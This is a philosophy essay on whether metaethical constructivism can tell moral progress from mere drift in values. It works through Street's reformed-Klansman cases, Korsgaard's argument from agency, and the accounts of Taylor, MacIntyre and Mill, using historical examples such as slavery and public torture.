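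Greif's example of the second difficulty is a closeted lesbian whose orientation conflicts with her religion, her fear of rejection and her moral disapproval of homosexuality. The method of adding up, which counts against the Klansman, might also imply that she should stay in the closet. Street herself says that if correctness depended on the arbitrary order in which we considered our values, there would be no fact about what our reasons are. There would then be no fact about whether some people in Alex's second position were mistaken.

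### Condemning the past by present values

Greif argues that if the third Alex is right to regret joining, then it was wrong for him to join, and he had a conclusive reason not to. On Street's theory, he had that reason only if it followed from his standpoint at the time, and it did not. So he is not right to regret joining. Greif calls this evaluative shortsightedness, and he thinks it also applies to the future. If I am going to change radically, I cannot correctly judge the person I will become, so I cannot set long-term goals for who I want to be.

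The claim about the future is too strong. Suppose the reformed Alex learns that moving back to his home town would gradually make him a racist again. Because he values equality now, he already has a reason not to move. Street's theory allows this reason, because it follows from his present standpoint and concerns something he can do now. He can have long-term goals on the same basis. He only has to give up the claim that his future racist self would be making a mistake.

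A constructivist can treat the past similarly by denying that "it was wrong" implies "he had a reason not to do it". Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, quotes Street as writing that if some people's values give them reason to commit atrocities, the rest of us have reason to band together and lock them up. Others can still have reasons to condemn an offender who has no reason to stop. The reformed Alex can therefore condemn what he did, apologise to the people he terrorised and testify against his old associates because of what he values now, while granting that he once had no reason to behave differently.

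Greif considers a related reply, that Alex's regret is really about the present and serves to show other people that he has changed. Greif answers that defenders of this reply would have to explain why regret seems to be about the past. But a constructivist doesn't have to claim that the regret is about the present. Alex regrets something he did years ago to particular people, and only the standard he judges it by is recent. He can apply that standard to his past actions, just as we can measure a medieval tower in metres although its builders had never heard of the metre.

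The reply lets Alex condemn his earlier self, but it doesn't support the thought that he has learned something. Suppose Ben makes the opposite change, growing up gentle and becoming a committed Klansman without acquiring any false beliefs. He looks back on his years of gentleness with disgust, and by his present values he is right to. The theory gives both men equally good grounds for condemning their earlier selves, so the reply doesn't show that Alex improved while Ben got worse. Alex also can't say, as converts usually want to, that he should have seen at the time that his values were wrong.

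Street could let the reformed Alex say correctly that he had a reason not to join the Klan by judging claims about a person's reasons from the standpoint of whoever makes the claim. But an old friend still in the Klan would also be correct to say that Alex had no such reason, and the two would no longer be contradicting each other. Street rejects this view, known as speaker relativism, and always judges a person's reasons by that person's own standpoint. This lets Alex and his friend disagree about a single question, but in the third version the friend is right.

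### Is the third Klansman possible?

Hopster disputes the case rather than accepting its consequences. He points out that it makes a large assumption, that the old Alex would have kept his racism even if he had been fully informed, coherent and imaginative. Hopster finds it peculiar that the reformed Alex, knowing this, would still criticise himself for not having come up with a reason to change. Perhaps Alex is confused, or perhaps the story makes no sense. If his criticism is legitimate, then there was a reason he could have recognised, and the case is the same as the second version.

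This explains away the third Alex's regret but doesn't show that he cannot exist. He is possible on Street's theory, since she allows that mere causes can change people's values. A man might leave the Klan because he fell in love, or because an illness softened him, even if nothing in his old values supported the change. It wouldn't be strange for him to criticise himself afterwards. Many people who have done terrible things sincerely feel worst about having been the kind of person who saw no reason not to do them. Anyone who calls them confused concedes most of what Jaeger said about hindsight.

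Hopster is more persuasive about how rare such a person would be. Human beings share nearly all of their evolutionary history, and with it many needs and preferences, as well as institutions and a growing stock of factual knowledge. Their actual values are a small part of what a creature could conceivably value. Street's examples of other possible values include thinking infanticide laudable and taking the fact that something is purple as a reason to scream at it. So when a person's values change, much usually stays the same, and the part that stays may have supported the change all along. C. P. Ellis, a Klan leader in Durham, North Carolina, left the Klan in 1971 after running a series of public meetings on school desegregation with Ann Atwater, a Black activist whom he had hated. He later said he had come to see how much her worries about her children resembled his own. By that account,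 his case fits the second version, and perhaps partly the first.

Converts can misremember their own past, though. A man who now values equality has a strong motive to remember that some part of him always did. He also knows his former standpoint only through memory, and his present values can influence what he remembers. Some people who describe themselves as like the second Alex may therefore have been like the third.

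A further problem with relying on what human beings share is that the old standpoint has to contain something that counts decisively against the old value, and a general similarity in outlook does not guarantee this. Maclure cites the psychologist Joshua Greene, who holds that the rules which helped people cooperate within groups developed alongside sharp distinctions between "us" and "them". If so, evolution gave Alex both the sympathy that counts against the Klan and the tribalism that supports it. Two standpoints can share both, and the outcome then depends on which is stronger in each person.

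Hopster uses the overlap to define a kind of objectivity, which he calls standpoint-invariance, that does not require moral facts independent of our attitudes. A moral judgment is objective to the degree that it follows from many different standpoints, and it would be fully objective if it followed from all of them however they varied. A judgment can follow from someone's standpoint even if they have not noticed that it does. If the wrongness of racial terror follows from nearly every human standpoint, including those of most Klansmen, it is highly objective in this sense, while a preference for hospitality over thrift probably is not.

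He argues that this graded notion fits how people ordinarily think. Jennifer Wright and colleagues asked participants to decide for themselves which issues were moral, and then to say whether at least one side in a disagreement had to be mistaken. Most classified both first-trimester abortion and robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as moral issues, but they treated abortion as objective in only 15 per cent of cases, compared with 60 to 85 per cent for the robbery. In a study by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, people firmly held that one side had to be mistaken when the disagreement was within their own culture, but they became more relativist as the other party became more foreign. The most foreign parties in the study were extraterrestrials.

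These findings weaken the claim that common sense supports realism, but they bear less directly on the Klansman's case. They concern disagreements between different people, and we may see a man's disagreement with his own past views differently. Also, unlike an alien, Alex lived in the same country, spoke the same language and probably went to the same church as people who found the Klan repulsive.

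Constructivists badly need a way to prefer one change in values to another without simply repeating the values held afterwards, and standpoint-invariance would give them one. A change that follows from the old standpoint, the new one and most others is better supported than a change that follows only from the new one. But the test depends on which standpoints we include. If we include every possible one, no judgment against torture is fully objective, because none follows from the standpoint of the perfectly coherent Caligula. Hopster suggests that we might not regard such creatures as moral agents, which is tolerable for a being as strange as Caligula. If we also exclude the third Alex, equality becomes invariant because we have removed the people from whose standpoint it does not follow, and a Klansman could make white supremacy invariant by the same method. If we include the third Alex,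 the reformed Alex can truthfully say that what he did was wrong from almost everyone's standpoint, but not that it was wrong from his own at the time.

### Breaking a value and changing it

All these defences depend on the second version, in which Alex betrayed values that he really held. Greif next objects that Street's theory gives us no way to distinguish a person who betrays a value from one who has dropped it. He returns to the smoker and supposes that the smoker's own values require him to quit. The smoker knows this, but says "To hell with it!" and decides to keep smoking indefinitely. He may be giving his health less weight than he thinks it deserves. Or he may now care less about it, in which case his standpoint has changed and he is making no mistake. He would behave the same way and say the same thing in either case.

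Greif argues that if we cannot tell the two apart, the theory cannot justify saying that anyone has mistaken the weight of his own values. The only mistakes left would be factual ones. This would be a serious loss in the Klansman example, because we could no longer distinguish the second version from the third. Whenever the second Alex put on his robes, we could equally well say that he had stopped valuing kindness.

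Greif is too quick to infer that there is no difference from the fact that we can't detect one. It may be hard to know whether a man has stopped loving his wife or is only neglecting her, but we don't conclude that the two are the same. We also have more evidence than a single decision. If Alex still cared about kindness, we would expect him to feel uneasy after a raid, to avoid hearing about the victims or to lie to his children about where he had been. A man who had dropped the value would have no reason to do any of this.

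But Street does need to say which states of mind make up a standpoint, and philosophers dispute her answer. Mitchell-Yellin's *Aligning with the Good* discusses Michael Bratman's objection to Street's proposal that a standpoint consists of the person's evaluative judgments. Bratman is best known for his work on plans and long-term policies, and if a standpoint consisted largely of those, a lapse would be easy to distinguish from a change. Someone who smokes one cigarette at a party has broken her policy against smoking without revising it. This would not settle Greif's case, because his smoker has adopted a new policy. The moral changes that matter most are also lasting. If a person lives for twenty years in a way that his old values forbade, Street needs a way to tell when he stopped betraying them and began to live by others, but she gives no rule for this.

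### When a mistake changes what is correct

Greif's last objection concerns people who make mistakes when they reflect on their values. In his example, a woman begins with five value judgments. Judgments 1, 2 and 3 survive scrutiny, but 4 and 5 do not. Two more judgments, 6 and 7, also follow from her standpoint, though she has not thought of them. She then makes some errors of reasoning.

| Stage | What she judges | What is correct for her |
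|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| After wrongly rejecting 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| After wrongly rejecting 2 and adopting 8 | 3, 4, 5, 8 | 4, 5, 8, 9 |

Nothing that was correct for her at the start is still correct by the end, and judgments 4 and 5, which were errors at first, are now true. This happened only because she made mistakes. Greif thinks this makes the distinction between moral truth and falsehood less clear, and he asks why anyone should make sacrifices for a value that may be correct only because she once reasoned badly.

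A constructivist can point out that the earlier-standpoint test detects each error as it happens. When the woman rejects judgment 1, her standpoint at that moment supports keeping it, so the change is a mistake. Mistakes also often change what we ought to do, as when a man who signs a lease because he misread the map still has to pay the rent.

The tenant can at least say that he ought not to have signed, and he may have good reason to get out of the lease when he can. The woman in Greif's example is worse off, because judgments 1 and 2 are no longer correct for her. If she discovers how she lost those judgments, her present standpoint gives her no reason to take them back, unless she values having reached her views by sound reasoning. Some people do value this, and for them the discovery would count against judgment 8. For everyone else, a bad argument, like the third Alex's love affair,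 can move a person to a new standpoint that then supplies the standard for judging the move. The woman can still learn from the test that she went wrong on the way, but only if someone remembers what she used to value and applies the test from that earlier standpoint.

### From one person to a society

Maclure thinks some of these difficulties arise because Street treats a standpoint as something each individual has separately. He accepts her Humean starting point but adds a collective standpoint, which people build up over generations through shared practices, argument and political struggle. He compares moral norms to money, which depends on human agreement even though no individual can make a banknote worthless by deciding not to value it. Likewise, in a society that has written equal dignity into its laws, the norm still applies to a person who refuses to regard others as equals, and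 still gives him some reason to comply.

The third Alex might then have had a reason to stay out of the Klan after all, one that came from his society and did not depend on anything he privately cared about. The United States had promised every person the equal protection of the laws in 1868. But many states also had segregation laws, and the Klan had millions of members in the 1920s. If prevailing norms give people reasons, those norms gave Alex reasons to join, too.

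Maclure handles conflicts of this kind with a method he takes from Rawls. We compare our moral convictions at every level, from broad principles to particular cases, and look for the view that best fits the ones we trust most. He applies this method to assisted dying. Many societies already let competent patients refuse treatment that would save their lives, and let doctors sedate dying patients into unconsciousness to relieve their pain. Maclure argues that people who accept these practices and value autonomy are inconsistent if they deny assisted dying to a competent person with a serious and incurable disease. He concedes that the method often permits more than one answer, and that people can build a coherent system out of contemptible beliefs.

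Maclure's main historical example is Canada's residential schools, which took Indigenous children from their families and forbade them to speak their own languages. Few Canadians defend the policy now. In Maclure's account, Indigenous peoples resisted, demanded recognition and slowly changed what other Canadians found acceptable. He does not think that Canadians simply realised the policy was wrong or followed an ideal procedure of reasoning. He expects most moral change to need this kind of pressure, because people who benefit from an injustice are good at rationalising it.

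This is a plausible account of how the change came about, and Maclure calls it progress. But white supremacists also organise, resist and claim to be victims of injustice, so resistance alone does not show that a change is progress. Maclure admits that his theory gives no grounds for criticising a society made up entirely of coherent Caligulas. He replies that actual societies are mixed and generally contain the moral resources to criticise unfair institutions. But they also contain the resources to defend those institutions. Maclure leaves moral progress to later work.

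Suppose a town abolishes segregation. For its Black residents this is an improvement by values they already held. It is also an improvement for white residents like the first two Alexes, whose support for segregation rested on false beliefs or clashed with their other values, even if they voted against the change. For residents like the third Alex it is not an improvement. Street's theory gives a verdict for each person but no way to combine these into a verdict on the town. If we go by the number of residents for whom the change is an improvement, whether the town has progressed depends on how many committed racists live there. If we give more weight to the people whom segregation harmed, we rely on a moral judgment, and the third Alex will ask whose standpoint it comes from. A constructivist could answer him only by finding something in his own standpoint that counts against segregation.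 Since none of his particular values do, it would have to be something he is committed to merely by being an agent.

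## Do the requirements of agency supply a fixed measure of progress?

Korsgaard thinks that the third Alex did have a reason to stay out of the Klan, simply because he was an agent, someone who acts for reasons. If acting for reasons commits everyone to certain principles, those principles stay the same when values change. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kantians expect them to include familiar moral reasons to keep promises, help other people and refrain from harming them. A society would then make moral progress as its beliefs, conduct and institutions came closer to the principles. A change in values that moved them neither closer nor further away would be drift.

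Such a measure would solve the problem of the desegregated town. The number of committed racists would not matter, because the change would pass the earlier-standpoint test even for them. Their old standpoint would already have contained the principles, whether or not they had noticed.

### From acting for reasons to valuing humanity

Korsgaard's main argument comes from *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Filled in slightly, the summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has five steps:

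1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. To answer, a person relies on some description under which she values herself, which Korsgaard calls a practical identity.
3. She can give up any one of these identities, but she needs some identity or other to have reasons at all.
4. She has this need because of her humanity, meaning her capacity to reflect and act for reasons. So when she treats any identity as a source of reasons, she is already treating her humanity as valuable.
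5. Other people have the same capacity, so she must value it in them too, or be incoherent.

In the encyclopedia's example, Camille is an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover, and each of these practical identities gives her obligations. She could stop painting, emigrate or leave Auguste. But if she gave up all her practical identities and found no others, nothing would count for her as a reason to do one thing rather than another. A Mafioso has practical identities too, and his loyalty may require him to kill. But his loyalty matters to him only because he values himself as someone who acts for reasons, and his victims also act for reasons. Korsgaard concludes that his way of life conflicts with one of his own commitments, and the same would be true of the third Alex.

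Critics attack step 4 by pointing out that the condition of a thing's value need not be valuable itself. A hospital is valuable only because people fall ill, for example, but illness isn't valuable. Korsgaard replies that the search for conditions can stop at principles that belong to acting for reasons. Even if that reply works, step 5 is still difficult. An egoist can agree that his humanity matters to him and that yours matters to you, without seeing why yours should matter to him. If he is wrong only because all people have equal moral standing, the argument has assumed moral universalism.

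Korsgaard's reply about step 4 also raises a problem for progress. She calls the principles constitutive standards, which a thing must meet to be the kind of thing it is. A house has to give shelter, so a heap of bricks that gives none isn't even a bad house. By the same reasoning, slaveholders who ignored the moral law would not have been agents at all, and a society of slaveholders could hardly have been morally worse than ours. Korsgaard answers that an agent has to be trying to follow the principles but may do it badly, as a house may have a leaking roof, which leaves room for improvement. But many slaveholders planned carefully, kept their word to their equals and carried out their decisions. Korsgaard has to show that they acted defectively *because* they held slaves, and for that she needs step 5.

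### Progress and motivation

People usually ask realists to explain moral progress, since realists must say why disagreement persists if there are moral facts to discover. In *The Varieties of Moral Improvement*, Arruda asks constructivists to explain it too. She defines progress, at a minimum, as the opportunity to learn moral facts and act on them, so the demand applies whether or not those facts depend on minds. She exempts some theories, such as error theory, which holds that moral claims are systematically mistaken.

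She adds that, for constructivists, progress also requires that people come to be moved by the right kind of moral judgments, or at least that they could. The judgments don't have to move people every time, and they can do so indirectly, for instance by producing a desire. Constructivists have good reason to accept this requirement, because they trace moral truth to agents' own capacities, and it would be strange if those capacities produced truths that could never move anyone. Liberti (2025), in *On the Relation between Epistemic Progress and Moral Progress*, also argues that better moral knowledge makes moral progress practically possible only if it comes with motivation to act.

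The condition turns moral progress into moral improvement, in which people aspire to be better moral agents. Arruda concludes that neither Street nor Korsgaard can fully account for this. Street can explain motivation, since on her theory a person's reasons come from what the person already cares about, but she cannot guarantee that the judgments which move people will be of the right kind. For example, the third Alex could become better informed and more coherent and still aspire only to be a better Klansman.

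Korsgaard can say which judgments are right. Arruda also thinks Kantians can easily explain how these judgments move people, because someone who believes she has a reason can form a desire to act on it. Korsgaard's account seems weaker at explaining the aspiration to improve. A person must already be trying to follow Korsgaard's principles to act at all. The principles explain why she has to be an agent of some sort, but not so clearly why she would want to be a morally better one.

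Arruda prefers Carla Bagnoli's constructivism about practical reason. In *Constructivism about Practical Knowledge* (2013), Bagnoli starts from the respect people feel for the capacity to govern themselves by laws they make. This feeling makes them aware of themselves as agents and shows that practical reason already moves them. Bagnoli objects to theories in which feeling only motivates people to act on conclusions they have already reached by reasoning. She thinks a person who feels respect is already moved, and must also be able to justify her conclusions to other rational people, which gives her something to get better at. In *Change in view*, Bagnoli adds that emotional engagement can change what matters to people. C. P. Ellis's meetings with Ann Atwater fit this description well.

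Arruda makes a good case that Bagnoli explains how people improve better than Street or Korsgaard does, but Bagnoli's theory is less useful for measuring improvement. Bagnoli denies that respect is a way of discerning what is right. She also holds that people's concerns, and the practices in which they recognise one another, help to determine how much any fact matters. The planters of the American South were strict about respect among gentlemen. To criticise them for respecting too few people, Bagnoli needs a requirement to respect every rational person, and she cannot get that from the feeling of respect alone. In *Starting Points* (2014), she defends constructivists against the charge that they rely on materials they have not constructed. She argues that a shared conception of rational agency is the starting point of justification, not its foundation. This may well answer the charge, but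 a starting point falls short of the fixed standard that Korsgaard promised.

The motivation condition also cannot separate progress from drift. Ben, who grew up gentle and became a Klansman, also came to be moved by new moral judgments, and he fails the condition only because of the word "right". The condition may also exclude too much. In *The Concept of Moral Progress*, Albersmeier (2022) distinguishes moral progress from improvements in the world that have nothing to do with agents. If Caribbean planters took their compensation and went on despising the people they had owned just as much, the law improved even though the planters did not.

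### Why be an agent?

David Enoch's objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) would apply even if all five steps were sound. Suppose being an agent does commit you to the moral law. A sceptic can say he would rather be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without that commitment. Trying to checkmate your opponent is part of playing chess, but this gives you a reason to checkmate her only if you have a reason to play.

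The objection matters because a fixed standard measures moral progress only if it has authority over us. We could score every society by how closely its laws follow the Code of Hammurabi, and the scores would not depend on anyone's present values. But a rising score would not count as progress, because the Code has no authority over us. Korsgaard's principles are supposed to have authority over every agent, and Enoch asks where that authority comes from.

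Defenders of Korsgaard's approach usually reply that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. You can leave a chess game to do something else, but if you do that for a reason, you are still acting as an agent. Enoch answers that being unable to stop an activity doesn't give anyone a reason to obey its rules. Being forced to play chess all day would not give a prisoner a reason to win.

David Velleman and others have a better reply. The prisoner can ask whether to care about winning because he has a life outside chess. Enoch's sceptic can't question agency from outside it in the same way. He wants a reason to be an agent, but only a being who already weighs reasons can ask for one or accept one. In asking, he has therefore already taken up the standpoint that he claims to be free to refuse.

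This is a good answer to someone who claims to stand outside all reasons, but it doesn't answer a sceptic who weighs reasons and denies only that this commits him to valuing other people's humanity. He thinks being an agent demands less than Korsgaard says. Street's perfectly coherent Caligula, who weighs reasons without valuing other people's humanity, would be an example. Luca Ferrero, who has defended the claim that agency is inescapable, holds that the claim works best as a defence and cannot support robust moral norms. The less agency involves, the harder it is to escape, but the less it can require of slaveholders. For the requirements of agency to have both authority and content, Korsgaard must show that merely weighing reasons already commits people to morality, which again depends on step 5.

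### Can such thin principles rank real changes?

Many philosophers, including Scanlon, have complained that the Categorical Imperative, Kant's test of whether everyone could act on a principle, is too thin to yield definite obligations. Most Kantians accept that rationality alone cannot supply a complete system of duties. But a measure of progress would be valuable even if it ranked only the most important changes.

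Slavery is the most promising case. Onora O'Neill, another Kantian constructivist, starts from the fact that people depend on one another and that neither instinct nor providence coordinates what they do. They can reason together only on principles that others could follow. She infers that a group of agents cannot coherently adopt principles that destroy or undermine the agency of any of its members, which rules out coercion and deception. A law that allows slavery puts one person's choices under another's control, which undermines agency about as directly as any law could. This objection to slavery doesn't depend on how much weight an era gives to equality or loyalty.

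A slaveholder could try to narrow the principle so that it permits only the enslavement of Africans, which would put him at no risk. O'Neill can answer that enslaved people are among those who must be able to follow the principle. To exclude them, the slaveholder would have to deny that they can reason, but his own laws presupposed that they could. Slave codes punished enslaved people for crimes, which makes little sense unless they could choose what to do, and several American states made it illegal to teach them to read. The Kantian argument is therefore strong against slaveholders who defended slavery by denying that its victims could reason. Other slaveholders knew that enslaved people could reason and did not care. Against them, the argument succeeds only if agents must value agency in everyone.

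Even so, a prohibition rules out wrong arrangements but doesn't rank them. Under the apprenticeships that followed the 1833 Act, many formerly enslaved people had to work up to 45 hours a week for their old masters without pay. This was surely better than slavery, but it was still coercion, and "closer to the principles" means little without a way to measure the distance. Musschenga and Meynen quote a graded standard that Ruth Macklin proposed in 1977. On her principle of humanity, one society is morally more advanced than another if its laws, customs and institutions show more recognition of people's dignity, autonomy or worth.

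Because Macklin looks at laws and customs, we can often tell when a society has improved by her standard. Musschenga and Meynen doubt that everyone would accept that standard, and they think it almost impossible to find values that everyone would endorse. They also doubt that sixteenth-century Dutch people would agree that their country has since made moral progress. If Korsgaard's argument worked, their agreement would be unnecessary, because they would be committed to human dignity whatever they thought about it. Macklin's standard would then be the best version of the Kantian measure. But Macklin adds a second principle, which ranks societies by their sensitivity to human pain and suffering. If a society became more respectful of autonomy and less sensitive to pain, we could not work out from the requirements of agency how to weigh the gain against the loss.

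Both of her principles concern only human beings, so a ban on cages for hens would not count as progress under either. Kant thought cruelty to animals wrong because it weakens the sympathy we need in our dealings with people. On his view, the ban would be progress only to the extent that it made people kinder to one another, which seems to miss the point of the ban. Korsgaard rejects Kant's view in her book *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She argues that many of the things we value, such as food, comfort and freedom from pain, are good for us because we are animals. She thinks that valuing them commits us to valuing what is good for other animals too.

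That would let a Kantian count better treatment of hens as progress, but it requires a bigger step than the one from valuing my own humanity to valuing yours. The original argument was that the capacity to act for reasons has value, and hens lack that capacity. An agent can grant that his own comfort matters, and even that every rational being's comfort matters, and still ask what commits him to valuing a hen's comfort.

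The requirements of agency seem unable to measure some changes. They do not rank hospitality above thrift, and few people would want them to. They also do not seem to settle whether filling public posts by examination is better than filling them with relatives. Many people would call the change to examinations progress, yet a family that openly appoints its own members need not coerce or deceive anyone. O'Neill accepts that the test of what others could follow leaves many moral questions open and that people need further argument to answer them. She also thinks that reason has a history, in which people develop standards through tolerance and free public criticism. But the further arguments people need depend on premises about what matters, which people usually take from the values they already hold. Where the answer depends on such premises, the measure can change with those values.

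## Can a change be judged by the step itself rather than by either set of values?

Some philosophers think we can recognise moral progress by looking at how people got from one set of values to the next. The step counts as progress if it corrected something that had gone wrong. Similarly, an accountant can know that fixing a mistake in a column of figures will improve the accounts without knowing the true total. A constructivist who could judge progress this way would not need to rank the two sets of values first, only to say what makes a step a correction and by whose standards.

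### Two tests and four results

The earlier-standpoint test checks whether the values people held before a change support it, and the later-standpoint test checks whether the values they held afterward do. Applying the earlier values correctly means removing factual mistakes and inconsistencies without adding any new values. Together the tests have four possible results.

| Values held before | Values held after | Example |
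|---|---|---|
| Support the change | Support the change | British gentlemen stop duelling |
| Oppose it | Support it | Public posts go to examination candidates and not to relatives |
| Support it | Oppose it | A fishing village sells its common land to a hotel |
| Oppose it | Oppose it | American police take bribes from bootleggers during Prohibition |

*Moral Revolution, Moral Reform and Moral Drift* (2020), a blog post about Robert Baker's book on moral revolutions, lists duelling among the practices on which Western opinion has reversed. People once thought it immoral for a gentleman not to defend his honour in a duel. But British gentlemen of 1800 also belonged to churches that condemned duelling, and English law treated killing a man in a duel as murder. So most of them had reasons within their own values to give up duelling, though a man who put honour above everything else did not.

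The villagers, who are invented, cared mainly about income and judged correctly that selling the common would raise it. Twenty years later they care more about the life they used to share on the common and wish they hadn't sold it. The police bribery of the 1920s is the easiest case to judge, since few people's values supported it at any time.

Almost any lasting change passes the later-standpoint test, so that test is a poor way to settle a conflict between the two, even though later people have seen how things turned out. People who come to hate a change usually try to reverse it, so the changes that last are mostly ones that people accept, and their children grow up taking the result for granted. The village is an exception only because the villagers can't buy their common back.

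The later-standpoint test also gives absurd results when a society reverses a change. Suppose the society with examinations went back to its old weights for loyalty and equality, and gave the posts back to relatives. This second change would pass the test too. If passing were enough for progress, the society would have improved twice and ended up with the same values and practices it started with.

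The earlier-standpoint test avoids this absurdity, since both changes fail it, but it is strict. Defenders of moral progress often hope to show that more changes pass by arguing that people opposed those changes out of ignorance. In *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, Smyth (2019) criticises the general claim that many false moral beliefs come from ignorance of non-moral facts. Slavery gives his doubts some support, since many slaveholders lived beside the people they enslaved and knew a good deal about their suffering.

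### Taylor on removing errors

The philosopher Charles Taylor (1989), in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, thinks people despair of moral argument because they demand considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to prove one side right. In a deep dispute, no considerations meet both conditions. Taylor replies that we can often argue about the transition from one view to another instead. We then claim only that people who hold the old view would gain by moving to the new one, which may itself be replaced by a better view.

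Taylor's simplest example is about eyesight. He imagines walking into a classroom and seeming to see a pink elephant with yellow polka dots. He shakes his head, rubs his eyes and looks again, and the elephant is still there. Although "definitely an elephant" was a less likely result beforehand than "maybe an elephant, maybe not", he trusts the second look more than the first because he knows that rubbing his eyes and looking carefully makes him see better. He believes the new view is better because he already knows the step was a gain, whereas we usually call a step a gain because the new view is better than the old one.

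Taylor finds the same pattern in moral life. Pete, an eldest son, screams at his parents, treats his younger siblings with arrogance and always feels cheated. He confusedly assumes that his family owes him more because he is the eldest. Once he recognises this assumption, he rejects it and comes to think that people shouldn't treat their families as he did. Taylor says Pete can be confident that he has grown morally because he would never have subscribed to the principle that the eldest is owed more.

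But if Pete would never have subscribed to the principle, his change passes the earlier-standpoint test. Taylor more or less accepts this, because he says that all arguments of this kind bring to light something the other person cannot repudiate. He adds that a standpoint contains more than its holder can put into words, and that people sometimes discover what they were committed to only by changing. This is useful, but it makes mistakes easier. A recruiter for a sect might persuade a lonely student that his doubts are really a fear of commitment. If the student joins, he will remember a confusion clearing up and feel as confident as Pete does. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know what each of them would have said beforehand, such as whether Pete, while he was still angry, would have rejected the principle if someone had stated it to him plainly.

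Taylor's main historical example is public torture. In 1757 a Paris court had Robert-François Damiens tortured to death before a crowd for attacking the king. Taylor thinks people at the time saw pain as a reason against such a punishment, but believed the need to restore order outweighed it. They saw human society as part of a meaningful cosmic order, so a dreadful crime called for a dreadful punishment to undo it and restore the balance. When people stopped believing in this order, the reason to avoid pain remained and had much less to outweigh it.

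If Taylor is right about what people believed, the decline of public torture passes the earlier-standpoint test, because it follows from an old concern together with a corrected view of the universe. He grants that there were other causes, some of them possibly sinister. A harder problem is that people could support such executions without any theory of the cosmos. A spectator who thought that horror deters traitors, or that traitors deserve agony, did not have to change his mind when people abandoned that cosmology.

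Taylor makes a similar argument about votes for women. He thinks that once people can imagine equal respect for all human beings, it seems right to them unless something weightier counts against it. Opponents of women's suffrage therefore had to defend an exception, for instance by claiming that women were less capable, and experience refuted that claim. But he admits that in many societies people cannot imagine such respect. He mentions Berber tribesmen who treat the chastity of their kinswomen as central to family honour. He also allows that reason may be unable to settle some disputes.

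### MacIntyre on traditions that fail

Pete's old values already contained what he needed, but Alasdair MacIntyre wanted to explain how people could have reason to adopt an outlook that contains something new. His essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (MacIntyre 2012, first published in 1977) begins with ordinary shocks. A man who believed his employers valued him highly suddenly loses his job, or a club whose members he took for close friends refuses to admit him. To recover, he needs a new account of his situation that also explains why his old beliefs had seemed sensible and how they misled him.

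MacIntyre thinks scientists get through crises in the same way, and he uses this against Thomas Kuhn's claim that successive scientific outlooks share no common measure. Aristotelians held that nothing moves without a mover, and looked in vain for whatever kept a cannonball going after it left the barrel. Galileo's successors assumed that a moving body keeps moving unless something stops it, so there was no mover to find. They could explain both the cannonball's motion and why the long search had failed, whereas the Aristotelians had no comparable explanation of Galileo's success.

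In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre extended this idea to moral traditions, meaning long-running arguments about how people should live. A tradition is in crisis when it stops solving its own problems by its own standards. Its members may then find that a rival tradition can solve those problems and explain why theirs could not. If so, they have reason to think the rival better, even though its concepts are new to them. MacIntyre's test is somewhat more generous than the earlier-standpoint test, because the old values have to show only that the tradition has failed, and need not support the particular solution.

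But many moral changes do not follow a crisis. In the society that gives posts to relatives, people rate the practice at 7.6 out of 10 and see nothing for examinations to fix. Opponents are also much easier to explain away in ethics than in physics. Abolitionists said that profit blinded the slaveholders, and slaveholders said that abolitionists were sentimental people who knew nothing about plantations. Neither side could point to a failure that its opponents already admitted, as the cannonball was in physics.

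Forstenzer observes in *Beyond Relativism* that MacIntyre's conception of progress treats incoherence as a general ill and the pursuit of truth as a general good. A constructivist can accept both judgments for people who value coherence and truth, as most people do to some degree. But members of a tradition that prizes obedience above truth could notice that a rival tradition explains more than theirs does and regard this as a temptation to resist.

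### Mill's experienced judges

We could judge a change by asking people who have lived on both sides of it, instead of studying how it came about. John Stuart Mill used such a test to compare pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He held that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, regardless of any feeling that they morally ought to. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought it better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig, and he argued that a pig that disagreed would do so because it knows only its own side.

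Mill's exclusion of moral feelings creates a problem for Sauer's version of the test, which compares whole social practices. A planter who lost his slaves and most of his income had lived both with slavery and without it, and he might truthfully report that life with it was more pleasant. His report counts in favour of slavery if we exclude moral feelings, but if we include them, the judges will apply whatever values they now hold.

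Mill knew that some people who have experienced both kinds of pleasure choose the lower. He replied that they have lost their capacity for the higher, which he compared to a tender plant that dies easily. That may be true of some people, but the reply also lets us disqualify any judge who prefers the lower pleasure. Taylor objects, more basically, that Mill cannot defend the "higher" pleasures by appealing to bare preference. An incurable smoker always wants a cigarette, but that doesn't show that he ought to smoke. Taylor thinks moral goals make a stronger claim on us. Nobody is at fault for no longer wanting a strawberry ice cream, but we would think a person brutish if he stopped caring about cruelty. A constructivist can accept this contrast, but must add that we are judging him by values he may no longer hold.

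The testimony of experienced judges is most useful when they started out on opposite sides. Frederick Douglass was born into slavery and escaped in 1838. Solomon Northup was born free, but kidnappers sold him into slavery in 1841, and he remained enslaved for twelve years. Both men condemned slavery, so a preference for the condition they grew up in cannot explain their agreement. Their agreement is good evidence about what it is like to be a slave, but much weaker evidence about how slaveholders, who had never been enslaved, should have weighed that experience against their own interests.

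### Approval that does not add up

Judging each step separately also creates a problem when there are many steps. Suppose people in the earlier society, which gives loyalty a weight of 0.8 and equality a weight of 0.2, will accept a shift of up to 0.2 in either weight. In each of the next three generations, loyalty loses 0.2 and equality gains 0.2.

| Weight of loyalty | Total shift since the start | Posts for relatives | Posts by examination |
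|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 7.2 |

People accept each step when it comes, but the total change is three times the largest shift the first generation would accept, and it reverses that generation's ranking of the two practices. With enough small steps, a society could move to any weights, or back again, without anyone objecting to the next step.

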